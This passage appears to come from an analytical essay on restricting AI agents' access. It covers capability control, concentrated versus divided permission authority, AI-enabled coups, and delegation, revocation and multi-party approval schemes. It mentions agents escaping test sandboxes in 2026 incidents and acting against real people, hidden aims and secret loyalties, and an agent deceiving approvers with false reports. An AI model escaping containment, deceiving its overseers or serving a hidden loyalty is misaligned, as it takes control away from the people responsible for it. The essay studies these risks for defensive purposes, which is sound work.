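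People can also raise *C* by rewarding cooperation. Carlsmith suggests, for example, giving a system limited control of a secure group of computers if it admits to having hidden aims. Such a reward can conflict with restriction because it is itself a form of access. Rewarding cooperation can also conflict with tripwires, because a system that people often test with false information has less reason to believe a real offer.

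Restriction and alignment also help each other. Developers can more safely study a system they don't trust if it has little access. When it attempts something forbidden and fails, they learn about its motives with much less harm than if it had succeeded. A system they do trust can search for gaps in the restrictions on other systems and do work that narrow permissions rule out, such as giving open-ended advice.

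Combining access restrictions with efforts to give AI systems good motives is most valuable when the two safeguards don't fail together. If one system in ten had bad motives and restrictions failed against one system in twenty, regardless of motive, only one in 200 would both want to do harm and be able to. But a system with bad motives will search for gaps in the restrictions. If restrictions failed against half of such systems, the figure would be one in 20, ten times higher.

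Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat capability control as a goal in its own right, separate from alignment. By capability control they mean hard limits on what a system may do, which should hold even when someone tries to get around them. They argue that alignment can't supply such limits because it depends on context. A model that refuses a dangerous request may agree if the user presents it as an educational exercise. They want the limits on some requests, such as those for detailed instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal, to hold in every context.

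They divide the available methods into three layers and conclude that none is enough by itself:

- Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. They have to find nearly all of it, and a model may still work out the missing knowledge from harmless facts.
- They can train the model not to use a dangerous ability. This often hides the ability without removing it, and further training can bring it back.
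- They can place controls around the finished model, including filters, monitors and limits on its tools. Some of these controls give firm guarantees, but a user who runs a downloaded copy can remove them.

Access restriction belongs to the last layer, which Siddiqui and colleagues consider a primary defence for agents that use sensitive tools such as bank accounts. For models that anyone can download, they think controlling the training data is the most robust defence. The best layer therefore depends on who runs the model, and access restriction is weakest when nobody is obliged to apply it.

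Some object that removing dangerous knowledge is futile because it is too closely connected with useful knowledge. Virology, for instance, serves both vaccine developers and people who want to make pathogens. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal may be impossible, but say that making the knowledge harder to extract would still stop most attackers, who have limited resources. This is a sensible aim for preventing misuse, but it offers less protection against a superintelligence, which might have the skill and patience that most human attackers lack.

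This case for combining layers is based on the known weaknesses of each one and doesn't include measurements of how well any combination performs. It mainly concerns abilities that people might misuse, so it doesn't show that three imperfect layers would contain a capable system with aims of its own. Such a system could look for one way past all three, for instance by working out a dangerous method from harmless facts and then describing it in an answer that the filters don't recognise.

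## What does it cost to concentrate authority over access?

The fifth condition for the sufficiency claim is that the people who grant access do so well. Stricter systems tend to have fewer of these people. At the payment company, one employee edits the permission store, and every limit on the three agents depends on her. If she makes a mistake, loses her password or decides to steal, the enforcement points will apply whatever she, or a thief using her account, has written in the matrix.

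### Why strict rules end up in few hands

Checking every request is easiest when requests can take only a few routes. Each extra checkpoint is another program that engineers have to get right and another place where someone may forget to update a rule. Rules that depend on past actions are a further reason to keep checkpoints few, because all the checkpoints have to share one history, as they do in AWS's Strands Box.

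Whoever writes the policy also needs to see all of it. The false €80,000 invoice passed through three agents, each with permissions that looked reasonable. If each agent had had a different manager, no manager would have had much reason to trace the whole chain. A manager who did notice the problem might still have lacked the authority to change the other agents' permissions.

An authority can use a secret key to sign every token or certificate it issues. Any server can then verify the signature without contacting the authority, so a huge number of servers can enforce decisions made in one place. Large email services and the web's security system both work this way. However, anyone who has the key, including a thief, can grant access.

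### What a single authority does well

Suppose a company has fifty departments, and each decides for itself what agents may read. If the sales department blocks an agent from reading customers' addresses, the agent might still get them from marketing. A single authority can apply the same rule to both departments.

A company with a single permission store can also revoke access faster. If it learns that an attacker has taken over an agent, it can withdraw all the agent's permissions with one change. If the permissions are spread across fifty departmental stores, someone first has to work out which stores gave the agent access, and the attacker keeps some access until the slowest department acts.

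Responsibility is clearer too when one team grants every permission. If the payment drafter was able to release money, everyone knows whom to ask about it. When several teams share the job, each may assume that another has checked. A single team can also employ specialists, whereas a small department may leave the work to whoever has time.

For a company with three agents, these benefits probably outweigh the drawbacks. The balance changes as more agents and more people depend on the same authority.

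### When the authority itself fails

Two well-documented failures involved authorities that vouched for people and websites rather than for AI agents, but the mechanism would be the same.

When someone opens her bank's website, her browser checks for a certificate showing that the site belongs to the bank. The certificate is signed by a certificate authority, a company that browser makers have chosen to trust. In the summer of 2011, an attacker gained control of all eight certificate servers at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and altered the logs to hide the intrusion, according to SecurityWeek. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* dates the first false certificate to 10 July and puts the total at 531. The false certificates covered 344 domain names, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

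One of the certificates was for google.com. Someone who could also intercept internet traffic in Iran used it to send people to fake Google sites, which their browsers accepted as genuine. iTnews reports that 298,140 network addresses were affected. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives a similar figure but warns that it is only an indication. It comes from counting the browsers that checked with DigiNotar whether a certificate was still valid, and not all browsers make this check.

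DigiNotar had no complete record of the false certificates, so browser makers couldn't cancel them one by one. They had to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether, which also invalidated its customers' legitimate certificates and caused serious trouble for many Dutch websites. The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* says that the attack also undermined certificates vital to the exchange of data between governments. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company, which went bankrupt that September.

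Independent auditors had examined DigiNotar every year, but investigators still found weak administrator passwords, insufficient logging and no antivirus protection. DigiNotar also didn't report the attack immediately, and ENISA thinks a prompt report would have limited the harm considerably.

The second case involved one of the world's largest technology companies. In May and June 2023, a group of hackers read email held by Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an investigation by a US public-private body, describes how they did it:

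1. Exchange Online lets a user in if she presents a token that carries a valid Microsoft signature.
2. The hackers had somehow obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could sign tokens for themselves.
3. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the way the service checked signatures made it work for businesses and governments too.

Together, the key and the flaw gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. The hackers, whom the Board links to the Chinese government, entered the accounts of only 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft thinks they limited themselves to avoid detection, so the small number of victims is weak evidence of how well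 the system was protected.

Regularly replacing signing keys limits how long a stolen one is useful. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and stopped entirely in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March of that year. Concentration probably made the delay more tempting, because replacing a key that so many services depend on can break them all.

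The case also shows the value of fast revocation. When Microsoft cancelled the key, the hackers almost immediately went back to trying to trick users into giving them access. But the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion should never have happened, and in March 2024 Microsoft still didn't know how the key had been stolen.

DigiNotar was one of about 600 certificate authorities. Browsers accepted a certificate for any website from any of them, so the web was only as secure as the weakest authority. ENISA therefore calls each one a single point of failure.

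### One authority or a hundred?

The number of authorities can vary separately from how much each one controls. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and each authority has a 2 percent chance per year of being compromised. An attacker who compromises an authority gains every agent that authority controls. The company could have one authority for all 1,000 agents or 100 independent authorities with ten agents each. It could also copy the web's design and let each of 100 authorities control all 1,000 agents.

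| Arrangement | Chance of losing any agents in a year | Chance of losing all of them | Average number lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | 2% | 2% | 20 |
| 100 authorities, ten agents each | 87% | almost zero | 20 |
| 100 authorities, 1,000 agents each | 87% | 87% | 867 |

The 87 percent is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, the chance that at least one of the 100 authorities is compromised. Under the second arrangement, the company would lose every agent only if all 100 were compromised in the same year, which has a probability of 0.02¹⁰⁰. The chance of losing more than 50 agents is about 1.5 percent.

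Dividing authority replaces a rare disaster with frequent small losses, but it doesn't reduce the average loss. Whether this is an improvement depends on the harm the company fears. If each lost agent can steal a fixed sum, concentrated and divided authority cost the same on average, though a company that couldn't survive the disaster would still prefer to divide authority.

Lost agents may also be more dangerous together, for instance because they can approve one another's requests. If the damage grows with the square of the number lost in a year, the average damage score is 20,000 with one authority and about 600 with 100 small ones. But if every agent can read the same secret, losing one does as much damage as losing them all, and dividing the authority 100 ways raises the yearly chance of a leak from 2 to 87 percent.

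The second arrangement also depends on two generous assumptions. One is that the authorities fail independently. If all 100 use the same software, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance each year of finding a flaw that gives access to every copy, the chance of losing everything is back to about 1 percent. The other assumption is that a small authority is as hard to compromise as a large one. DigiNotar's passwords suggest that it may not be, although Microsoft's experience shows that large organizations can be compromised too. If each small authority had a 5 percent chance of being compromised, the average loss would rise from 20 agents to 50.

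### Decisions made far from the work

A central authority also has to know which permissions to grant. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) gave the classic account of why this is hard. He was arguing against central planning, in which one body directs a whole economy. He pointed out that much of the knowledge such a body would need consists of facts about a particular time and place, such as a machine standing idle or a ship with an empty hold. The people on the spot know these facts, but the facts may change before anyone can report them.

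Summaries don't solve the problem, because they lump together things that differ in important ways. A central security team may see only that an agent wants permission to read a database, while an accountant who uses the database every day knows that one table holds office addresses and another holds salaries. Noyan's trial had much the same problem with its single permission to read databases.

This argument only partly applies to access. Hayek accepted that chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, and knowledge of software flaws is closer to scientific knowledge than to knowing about an idle machine. The accountant is unlikely to know that attackers have started hiding instructions in invoices. Hayek also thought that local decisions work only if people get enough information about the rest of the economy, and that prices provide it. When the price of tin rises,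 a manufacturer uses less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Permissions have no such price. A manager who gives her agent access to the salary table gets the benefit, while her colleagues bear most of the risk, and no price shows her how large that risk is. The budget that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose for borrowed permissions is a little like a price, but its designers choose the numbers, whereas prices in Hayek's economy emerge from many people's decisions and so reflect knowledge that no designer has. Local managers are therefore probably better at judging what a task needs, and a central team at judging what a permission could expose.

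Even a central team that knows everything it needs takes time to decide. In the simplest model of a queue, with requests arriving at random and some taking longer than others, the average time from request to decision is

*T* = 1 / (*c* − *a*)

where *c* is the number of requests the team can decide in a day and *a* is the number that arrive. Suppose the team can decide 50. If 40 arrive each day, the average request takes a tenth of a working day. If 49 arrive, it takes a whole day. The workload has grown by less than a quarter and the delay has grown tenfold. A thousand agents that each needed a new permission once a month could easily produce this many requests.

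The company can shorten the queue of access requests by hiring more reviewers, but keeping queues short requires spare capacity, so the reviewers will often have little to do. It can also let software decide, which brings back the errors of automatic classifiers, or approve requests faster by reading them less carefully. If the queue stays long, managers have a reason to ask for broad permissions once instead of narrow ones every week.

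### Depending on a gatekeeper

People who rely on an authority often can't check its work. The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion because it had bought a more expensive Microsoft licence, which included a log of who had opened which mailbox. Its security staff had written their own alert for unusual entries in the log. Few if any other victims had this log.

The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft a week after the State Department had found it. Microsoft then switched on the better logging, but couldn't supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and recommended that cloud companies provide adequate logs at no extra charge.

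Customers also relied on Microsoft to explain what had gone wrong. In September 2023 the company said how the hackers had probably got the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for this, and acknowledged the mistake to the Board in November. But it didn't correct its public statement until the following March, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. For six months, anyone using the statement to judge whether the problem was fixed had the wrong information.

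A dissatisfied customer can threaten to leave only if leaving would help. It would not have helped in the certificate system, because even if a website bought its certificate from a more careful authority, browsers would still have accepted a false one from DigiNotar. ENISA observed that websites therefore had little incentive to choose a secure authority.

Larger gatekeepers are harder to punish. Four months before the DigiNotar attack, a hacker had attacked Comodo, a certificate authority with about a quarter of the world market. Browser makers could drop DigiNotar and disrupt only one country, but dropping Comodo would have disrupted websites all over the world. ENISA suggested that such companies might be too large to fail. If so, revocation, the main remedy against a bad authority, is hardest to use against the authorities that could do the most harm.

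### When the authority abuses its power

DigiNotar and Microsoft were careless, but neither wanted the attackers to succeed. An authority might also misuse its power deliberately, and restrictions on agents don't prevent this if the authority can change those restrictions. The sufficiency claim is that a correctly restricted system is under control, but it leaves open who controls the system. If a general has sole authority over an army's robots, perfect enforcement of their restrictions makes him more dangerous.

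Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a few people, or one, might use AI to seize a country. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. Three things could make such systems dangerous in the hands of a small group:

- **Exclusive access.** Only a few leaders can use the most powerful systems.
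- **Singular loyalty.** Systems that replace soldiers or officials openly obey one person.
- **Secret loyalty.** Systems appear to serve an institution but actually serve someone else, who arranged this during their development.

Efforts to make AI safe can lead directly to exclusive access. A company that builds a system with dangerous abilities has good reasons not to release it, and may also keep most employees away from it. But its chief executive could demand unmonitored access, saying the job requires it, and a head of state could cite national security. Employees would find it hard to refuse either. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, the company may no longer need to give many researchers access, and the access controls would then be strict for everyone except the people in charge.

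A short lead could matter a great deal. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate that, if AI systems took over all AI research, there would be a 40 percent chance of better software alone bringing three years of progress within four months. Rivals four months behind might then be unable to tell what the leading system could do, or whether it had a secret loyalty.

Today even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire and officials sometimes resign, which limits what a leader can do. Robots and AI agents that obey whoever controls their permissions would remove this limit. Automating a small part of an army might be enough for a coup, since coups have succeeded with very few soldiers when the rest did not intervene. Davidson and colleagues cite the 1981 coup in Ghana, which succeeded with ten soldiers.

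The argument is uncertain because it depends on AI systems far more capable than those of 2025, and two of its three dangers also require governments or armies to deploy them widely. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. They reply to the objection that most wouldn't by arguing that a person may start with moderate ambitions and go further when an opportunity appears, in which case concentrated authority is itself part of the danger.

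They don't recommend releasing every dangerous ability to the public, since giving everyone military research abilities, for example, would help terrorists. But giving those abilities to only one person would help him take over, so they favour giving access to several independent bodies that watch one another. They also recommend security measures that even a company's most senior executives can't bypass.

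Davidson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to proposals for merging the leading AI companies into a single national project. They would avoid a merger unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. A merger could reduce the pressure to race, pay for more safety work and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models. But if one project supplied every AI system that the government and army used, a single hidden flaw or loyalty would affect all of them. Nobody outside the project would have enough expertise to look for it, and an audit by the project's own AI systems would prove little if those systems were disloyal too.

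In an interview summarized in Foresight Institute's *Paperclips and Pyramids*, the computer scientist Mark Miller worries more about one entity gaining unchecked power than about the "paper clip scenario", a thought experiment in which a machine pursues a trivial goal at humanity's expense. Miller, who with Shapiro distinguished a program's permissions from its reach, thinks dispersing power isn't enough and that institutions also need a structure like the separation of powers in a constitution.

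Nobody has measurements that could settle which danger is greater, and the two are connected. Davidson and colleagues point out that someone might stage a coup with systems that were only pretending to be loyal, and then lose power to them. Concentrated authority would also help a misaligned system, because it would have to deceive or persuade only one person to gain access to everything.

### Tight control or resilience?

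Similar disagreements arise over who in the world should be able to build and run powerful AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for tight control, on the grounds that terrorists could use AI to design biological weapons or attack power grids. It proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips somewhat like the materials for nuclear weapons, by tracking the chips and stopping smugglers. It also proposes that companies guard their models against theft and prevent customers from misusing them.

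Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that attempts to keep AI in a few hands will fail as the knowledge spreads and costs fall. In the meantime, they think, such attempts do harm by reducing competition and leaving many products dependent on the same few models, so that one weakness affects them all. A society that has relied on keeping AI scarce will also be badly prepared if someone leaks a model. They would rather make society better able to withstand misuse and accidents, which they call resilience, by strengthening the defences of likely targets, such as the computers that hackers attack.

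Part of the dispute is over how long tight control can last. If Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is right that comparable hacking models will be free to download during 2027, restricting the current ones delays wide access by roughly a year. That delay is much more valuable if banks and hospitals use it to repair their systems than if they take the restrictions as a reason to wait.

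For resources that people can't copy, control may last much longer. Advanced chips come from very few factories, and a laboratory needs a source for any dangerous DNA it uses. The case for resilience is also weaker here, because a society can't always recover from a first failure. It can't undo a pandemic the way it can restore a hacked database from a backup. Tight control therefore seems most justified for scarce physical resources whose misuse would do irreversible harm, and least justified for software that will soon be freely available.

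This distinction doesn't remove the risks of concentrating authority. A body that could track every advanced chip, and perhaps switch chips off, would have great power over its competitors and critics. It would also attract anyone hoping to repeat the theft of Microsoft's key on a larger scale.

### Who holds this authority in late 2026?

No single body decides what frontier AI systems may reach. Authority depends mostly on whose computers the systems are running on:

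| Holder | What it decides | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | What their own agents can reach in training, testing and internal work | OpenAI isolated its test machines more strictly after the Hugging Face incident |
| Testing companies | How to connect the test environments they run | A fault at Irregular affected tests of models from four laboratories |
| Government institutes | What models can reach in the institutes' own tests | AISI paused its riskiest tests after agents acted against real people |
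| Software and cloud suppliers | Which limits are available, and which apply by default | GitLab added a setting that stops a job if its sandbox can't start |
| Customers | What agents can reach in their own systems | Several American banks cut their agents' access |

Security agencies in five countries have jointly advised organisations on how to set agents' permissions, but it is the organisations that grant them.

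The laboratories have the most important share of authority over access, because they run the newest models before anyone else does, sometimes without the safeguards they add for the public. They are well placed to restrict these agents because they know the systems better than outsiders do and can revoke a credential within minutes. They have also been willing to stop some valuable work, as OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all did after the incidents of 2026.

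A laboratory that restricts its own agents slows its own research. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built the agents, set their limits, received the warnings and decided when testing could resume. It restarted the tests after repairing the flaws it knew about, and agents soon found another way out. An outsider with no stake in the tests might have kept them paused for longer, but might also have known too little to recognise the warnings.

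The companies' authority can overlap in ways none of them would have chosen. Each of the four laboratories that used Irregular's test environment formally controlled its own tests, but for that one fault, the effect was as if a single authority controlled them all.

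## Can authority over access be divided without losing control?

The payment company could divide the authority of the employee who edits its permission store. It could let agents pass on parts of their own permissions, have different people propose and approve each change, require several people to agree, or publish every change so that outsiders can object. Each method reduces the company's dependence on one person but makes something else slower or harder to trace. For dangerous permissions, the most promising arrangement is to require several people to agree before granting access but let any one of them withdraw it.

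### Passing on a narrower permission

Suppose invoices pile up at the end of the month, and the payment drafter starts a helper to handle a cleaning firm's €600 bill. If the payment service uses an access control list, someone has to add the helper to it. Miller and colleagues point out that these lists suit a fairly stable set of users, such as people with accounts, but are hard to keep up to date when programs constantly appear and disappear.

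Capabilities allow the drafter to arrange the helper's access itself:

1. The drafter creates a small forwarding program that accepts one request, for a draft of up to €600 to the cleaning firm.
2. It gives the helper a capability for the forwarder, but none for the payment service.
3. The helper sends its request to the forwarder, which passes it on to the payment service.
4. The drafter can tell the forwarder to stop at any time.

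If the helper has shared its capability with another program, stopping the forwarder cuts off both programs. The drafter can delegate only to programs it can already contact, so the company can limit how far permissions spread by limiting which programs each one can contact.

A forwarder has to keep running for as long as anyone uses it. Agents on different companies' machines may find it easier to carry signed tokens. *CAPMAS*, a system by Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), uses tokens called Macaroons, to which any holder can add restrictions. Let *K* be a secret that only the company's access server knows, and *H* a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Then:

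*s*₀ = *H*(*K*, "create drafts")

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "cleaning firm only")

*s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "at most €600")

The drafter gives the helper the three pieces of text and *s*₂. The helper can add a fourth restriction by calculating *s*₃. To remove the €600 limit, it would need *s*₁, which it can't work out from *s*₂. The server repeats the calculation from *K* and rejects any token whose text and final value don't match.

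In tests, adding a restriction this way took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 milliseconds to get a new token from a central server. But a complete request took 10.8 seconds on average, about ten of them spent on the language models, so the saving hardly matters yet. Veski and colleagues expect it to matter more as models get faster and agents more numerous.

The calculation guarantees that a permission never grows as agents pass it on, but not that it shrinks enough. A careless or malicious drafter could pass all of its own permissions to the helper. *CAPMAS* assumes that the agents' ordinary code isn't malicious, although their models may make mistakes. The sufficiency claim has to hold without that assumption, so the company has to set safe limits on the first token before any agent receives it.

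*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) starts with much tighter permissions. Its sample banking policy lets an agent make one payment within 30 seconds, and the recipient's details can't come only from text a stranger might have written. An agent can pass on a permission only within the same session, and only to kinds of agent the policy names. The passed-on permission covers the same action and resource, and can't last longer or allow more uses than the original.

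No attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 under this system on two standard benchmarks, although the researchers ran each test only once. The sample policy doesn't limit the amount, so an inflated bill from a genuine supplier could still get through. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their system can't make up for a policy that permits too much or trusts the wrong source.

Delegation also makes it harder to tell who has access. As with Miller and Shapiro's caretaker, a list of everyone with permission on the payment service would omit the helper, which has permission only on the forwarder. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that every handoff preserve the whole chain, from the responsible person or institution to the program that finally acts.

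### Taking a permission back

Revoking access becomes complicated when more than one party has authorised an agent. Suppose the purchasing and facilities departments have each authorised the drafter, and purchasing withdraws. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes two common mistakes. One is to cancel everything below the withdrawn authorisation, which would stop the drafter and its helpers even though facilities still needs them. The other is to revoke access only within the system's own organisation, which might leave a helper running at an outside firm after its only authorisation has ended.

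Their rule avoids both. Let *N*(*G*) be the set of agents that a chain of valid authorisations connects to a trusted starting point in the network *G*. If someone withdraws authorisation *e*, the agents that should lose access are

*N*(*G*) ∖ *N*(*G* without *e*)

The drafter therefore keeps its access until both departments withdraw their authorisation. But if they withdraw at the same moment and the software handles each withdrawal separately, each check will count the other department's authorisation as still valid, and the drafter will keep its access although nobody authorises it. To prevent this, the software has to remove both authorisations before it checks who has lost access.

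Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 500 recorded runs of 25 workflows. It preserved access in all 320 cases where the cruder method would have cut off a shared agent that still had a valid authorisation. The rule applies where any one grantor can authorise access, so an attacker needs to compromise only one, as with the web's certificate authorities. It doesn't cover arrangements where several grantors must agree, or delays in receiving notice of a withdrawal.

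Even prompt news may not stop work that is already under way. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual ways of stopping an agent may leave some of its work running:

| What the company does | What that establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the task | A service has accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work that the task started elsewhere finishes |
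| Ends the agent's process | One program has stopped | Other agents, timers and queued messages carry on |
| Revokes the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it still work, or a service completes a job it has already accepted |

When a company withdraws an authorisation, the approver may already have scheduled a payment with the bank. Zhu and Wang's procedure first stops anyone from issuing new permissions under the withdrawn authorisation. Every service then blocks further actions that depend on that authorisation, and the company accounts for all messages in transit. If a service can't report its state, the result is "indeterminate" and doesn't count as success. In a small test without real outside services, late actions got through when the company had only cancelled the task or stopped new permissions, but not after the services had installed their blocks.

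Letting permissions expire is simpler. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which an agent's credentials depend on regular proof that its parent is still active. If each proof lasts five minutes, the drafter's helpers can keep working for about five minutes after the company shuts the drafter down, which is long enough to copy a password. Honest helpers also stop if the drafter merely crashes.

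*CAPMAS* makes revocation immediate by having services check with the central server before every action. Agents can narrow permissions on their own, but they need the server's approval to use them. Work stops if the server fails, and an attacker who controls it can approve any action. *CAPMAS* therefore divides the delegation of permissions but leaves final authority with the server.

### Separating proposals from approvals

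Separation of duty means that one party proposes an action and another approves it, so that neither can complete it alone. The company does this for payments but not for permissions, where the same employee decides on each change and enters it. Department managers, who know the tasks, could propose changes, and a security officer, who knows the risks, could approve them.

Software can enforce part of this separation. An *AgentCap* policy can forbid any session from holding two conflicting permissions, such as drafting payments and releasing them. But the rule applies only within a single session, so someone who controls agents in two sessions might get both permissions. To prevent this, the company would also have to track who controls each agent.

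A second party adds little if it sees only the evidence the first supplies. The payment approver released €80,000 because it checked the draft against the false ledger entry the draft was based on. A delivery record from the warehouse would be a much better check, as long as neither the reader nor the drafter could change it.

The approval also has to match what actually happens. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) warns that a delayed action can run after its approval is no longer valid. If a supplier's bank details change while an approved payment is waiting in a queue, someone should check the payment again. One scheme in the survey ties the user's approval to an exact description of the operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only an operation that matches the description.

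Zhou and Zhang also argue that each boundary needs its own decision. An assistant preparing a confidential report may have permission to read the records, but it needs further permission to process them on an outside service, share the draft with a reviewer and send out the final version. If a different person makes each decision, one bad decision does less damage, but the assistant will often have to wait. According to Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*, Singapore's framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, particularly for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also advises organisations to consider how they present approval requests.

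### Requiring three of five people to agree

For its most dangerous permissions, the company could appoint five people and require any three to approve a grant. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, meaning that an attacker controls their approval or they have turned dishonest. If they fail independently, the chance that at least three are compromised is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012

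or about 0.12 percent. The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose three or four people out of five.

Now suppose each person has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable. The company can't get three approvals if at least three people are away, and the same formula with 0.10 gives a chance of about 0.86 percent. Other rules give different results:

| Approvals required | Chance that misuse is possible | Chance that approval is blocked |
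|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 5% | 10% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 19% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of five people is better than relying on one person on both counts. The main drawbacks are that it takes up five people's time and that reaching three of them causes delay. It also gives an attacker five people to target instead of one. The chance that at least one is compromised is 23 percent, and although that person can't grant access alone, an attacker could learn a lot from the requests they see.

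The permission store can enforce the rule by requiring three signatures. If a service accepts only one signing key, the company can divide it among several people. One long-established method uses a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key. Each person gets one point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola, but many parabolas pass through any two, so two people can't work out the key. But if three people combine their points on one computer, an attacker who controls that computer gets the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this by letting the three sign jointly without assembling the key.

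Requiring three people to agree would make revocation dangerously slow during an attack. The company can avoid this by letting any one of the five suspend a permission at once, while still requiring three to restore it. A compromised person could then stop honest work by suspending permissions. The company can probably accept some late bills from a payment agent, but needlessly suspending a permission for an agent that helps run a hospital could be as dangerous as wrongly granting one.

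The 0.12 percent figure depends heavily on the five people being compromised independently. As with the hundred authorities, shared software would undo much of the benefit. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw that compromises all five people's copies, the chance of misuse rises to about 1.1 percent, almost ten times as high.

A common employer can have the same effect without any software flaw. If the chief executive can dismiss all five, her order may outweigh their separate judgments. Pressure can also arise without an order. On the last day before an important launch, each person might have a 50 percent chance of approving an unsafe permission. Even if they decide independently, the chance that at least three approve it is then also 50 percent, no better than with one person. An agent could create similar pressure by sending all five the same persuasive but false report.

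The company could choose people who work for different employers and use different software, and have them gather their own evidence. But outsiders may take longer to decide and understand the work less well, and the company would have to show them confidential information.

### Publishing every grant

A wrongful grant is harder to hide if everyone can see it. The web adopted this idea after DigiNotar's failure, in a system called Certificate Transparency:

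1. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within a day.
3. The website presents the promises along with its certificate, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates without them.
4. Website owners, or services working for them, watch the logs for certificates they didn't request.

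An attacker with a false certificate for google.com would therefore have to either publish it where Google could see it or present it without the promises, in which case those browsers would reject it.

The logs are designed so that their operators can't rewrite them without being detected. A log's software calculates a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one remains. Changing any certificate changes the final fingerprint. Proving that a certificate is in a log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* fingerprints, or 30 for a billion certificates. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so the people monitoring it have to compare the final fingerprints they receive.

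An AI laboratory could treat its most dangerous permissions the same way. If enforcement points refused any permission that wasn't in the log, an executive couldn't secretly give a model internet access without also defeating the enforcement points. *AgentCap* already does something similar within one organisation by recording every decision and putting the record's number into the token before signing it. Outsiders would still have to trust the organisation to show them all the records.

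Publishing a log of permissions doesn't prevent a bad grant, and an agent may do harm before anyone reads the log. Publication works best when someone can easily recognise a wrongful entry. Google can spot a certificate it didn't request, but an outsider who reads that an agent may use a database can't tell whether the agent should have that access. A full list of permissions would also help attackers choose targets. The laboratory could publish only fingerprints of the entries and show the details to auditors, but then far fewer people could notice a problem.

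### What outside auditors can check

Auditors can compare the permissions in force with those that people approved, and look for tokens that have no matching record. They can also test whether revoked credentials still work and check whether five supposedly independent approvers use separate keys and software.

Missing records are harder to detect than false ones. In *VERA*, Liu and colleagues require an agent that loses access to have a signed, complete list of the authorisations it had accepted, and the participating organisations sign a list of all authorised agents. An auditor can compare these lists to confirm who should have lost access, without relying on a central server. This works only for the authorisations and withdrawals that the auditor has seen, and *VERA* doesn't solve the problem of an organisation that signs contradictory records.

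No audit can show that an agent will use a valid permission honestly, or that nobody has overlooked a covert channel. Auditors also see a system only for a limited time, while its permissions may change every hour. DigiNotar, a certificate authority, was hacked despite yearly audits. Continuous access would help auditors keep up, but they would then need permissions of their own, which an attacker could steal.

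### Dividing the work among companies

Most companies don't build their own agents or own the computers that run them, so several organisations already share control over access. The 2026 Singapore Consensus divides the work of applying least privilege as follows:

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Agent developers | Tie permissions to the current task, define which actions are out of bounds, check access to tools before use, and limit the rate of requests so that attempts to gain more access show up |
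| Deployers | Adapt the permissions to their own setting, require fresh authorisation for actions outside them, and keep agents from having excessive access to the machines they run on |
| Cloud platforms | Supply isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks |

Unlike the five approvers, these parties don't check one another. If each does its part correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed together only about 86 percent of the time. Their duties overlap a little. For example, an isolated environment limits the damage when a deployer grants too much access.

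Responsibility for isolating an agent depends on who controls the product. If an agent developer or model provider sells the finished product, it should enforce the isolation. Otherwise, the deployer and the cloud provider share responsibility. A company that runs someone else's agent on a rented machine might assume that the cloud provider has switched on the sandbox, while the cloud provider assumes that the company has. A contract that makes one party responsible for testing the sandbox would prevent this misunderstanding more reliably than a general statement that both are responsible.

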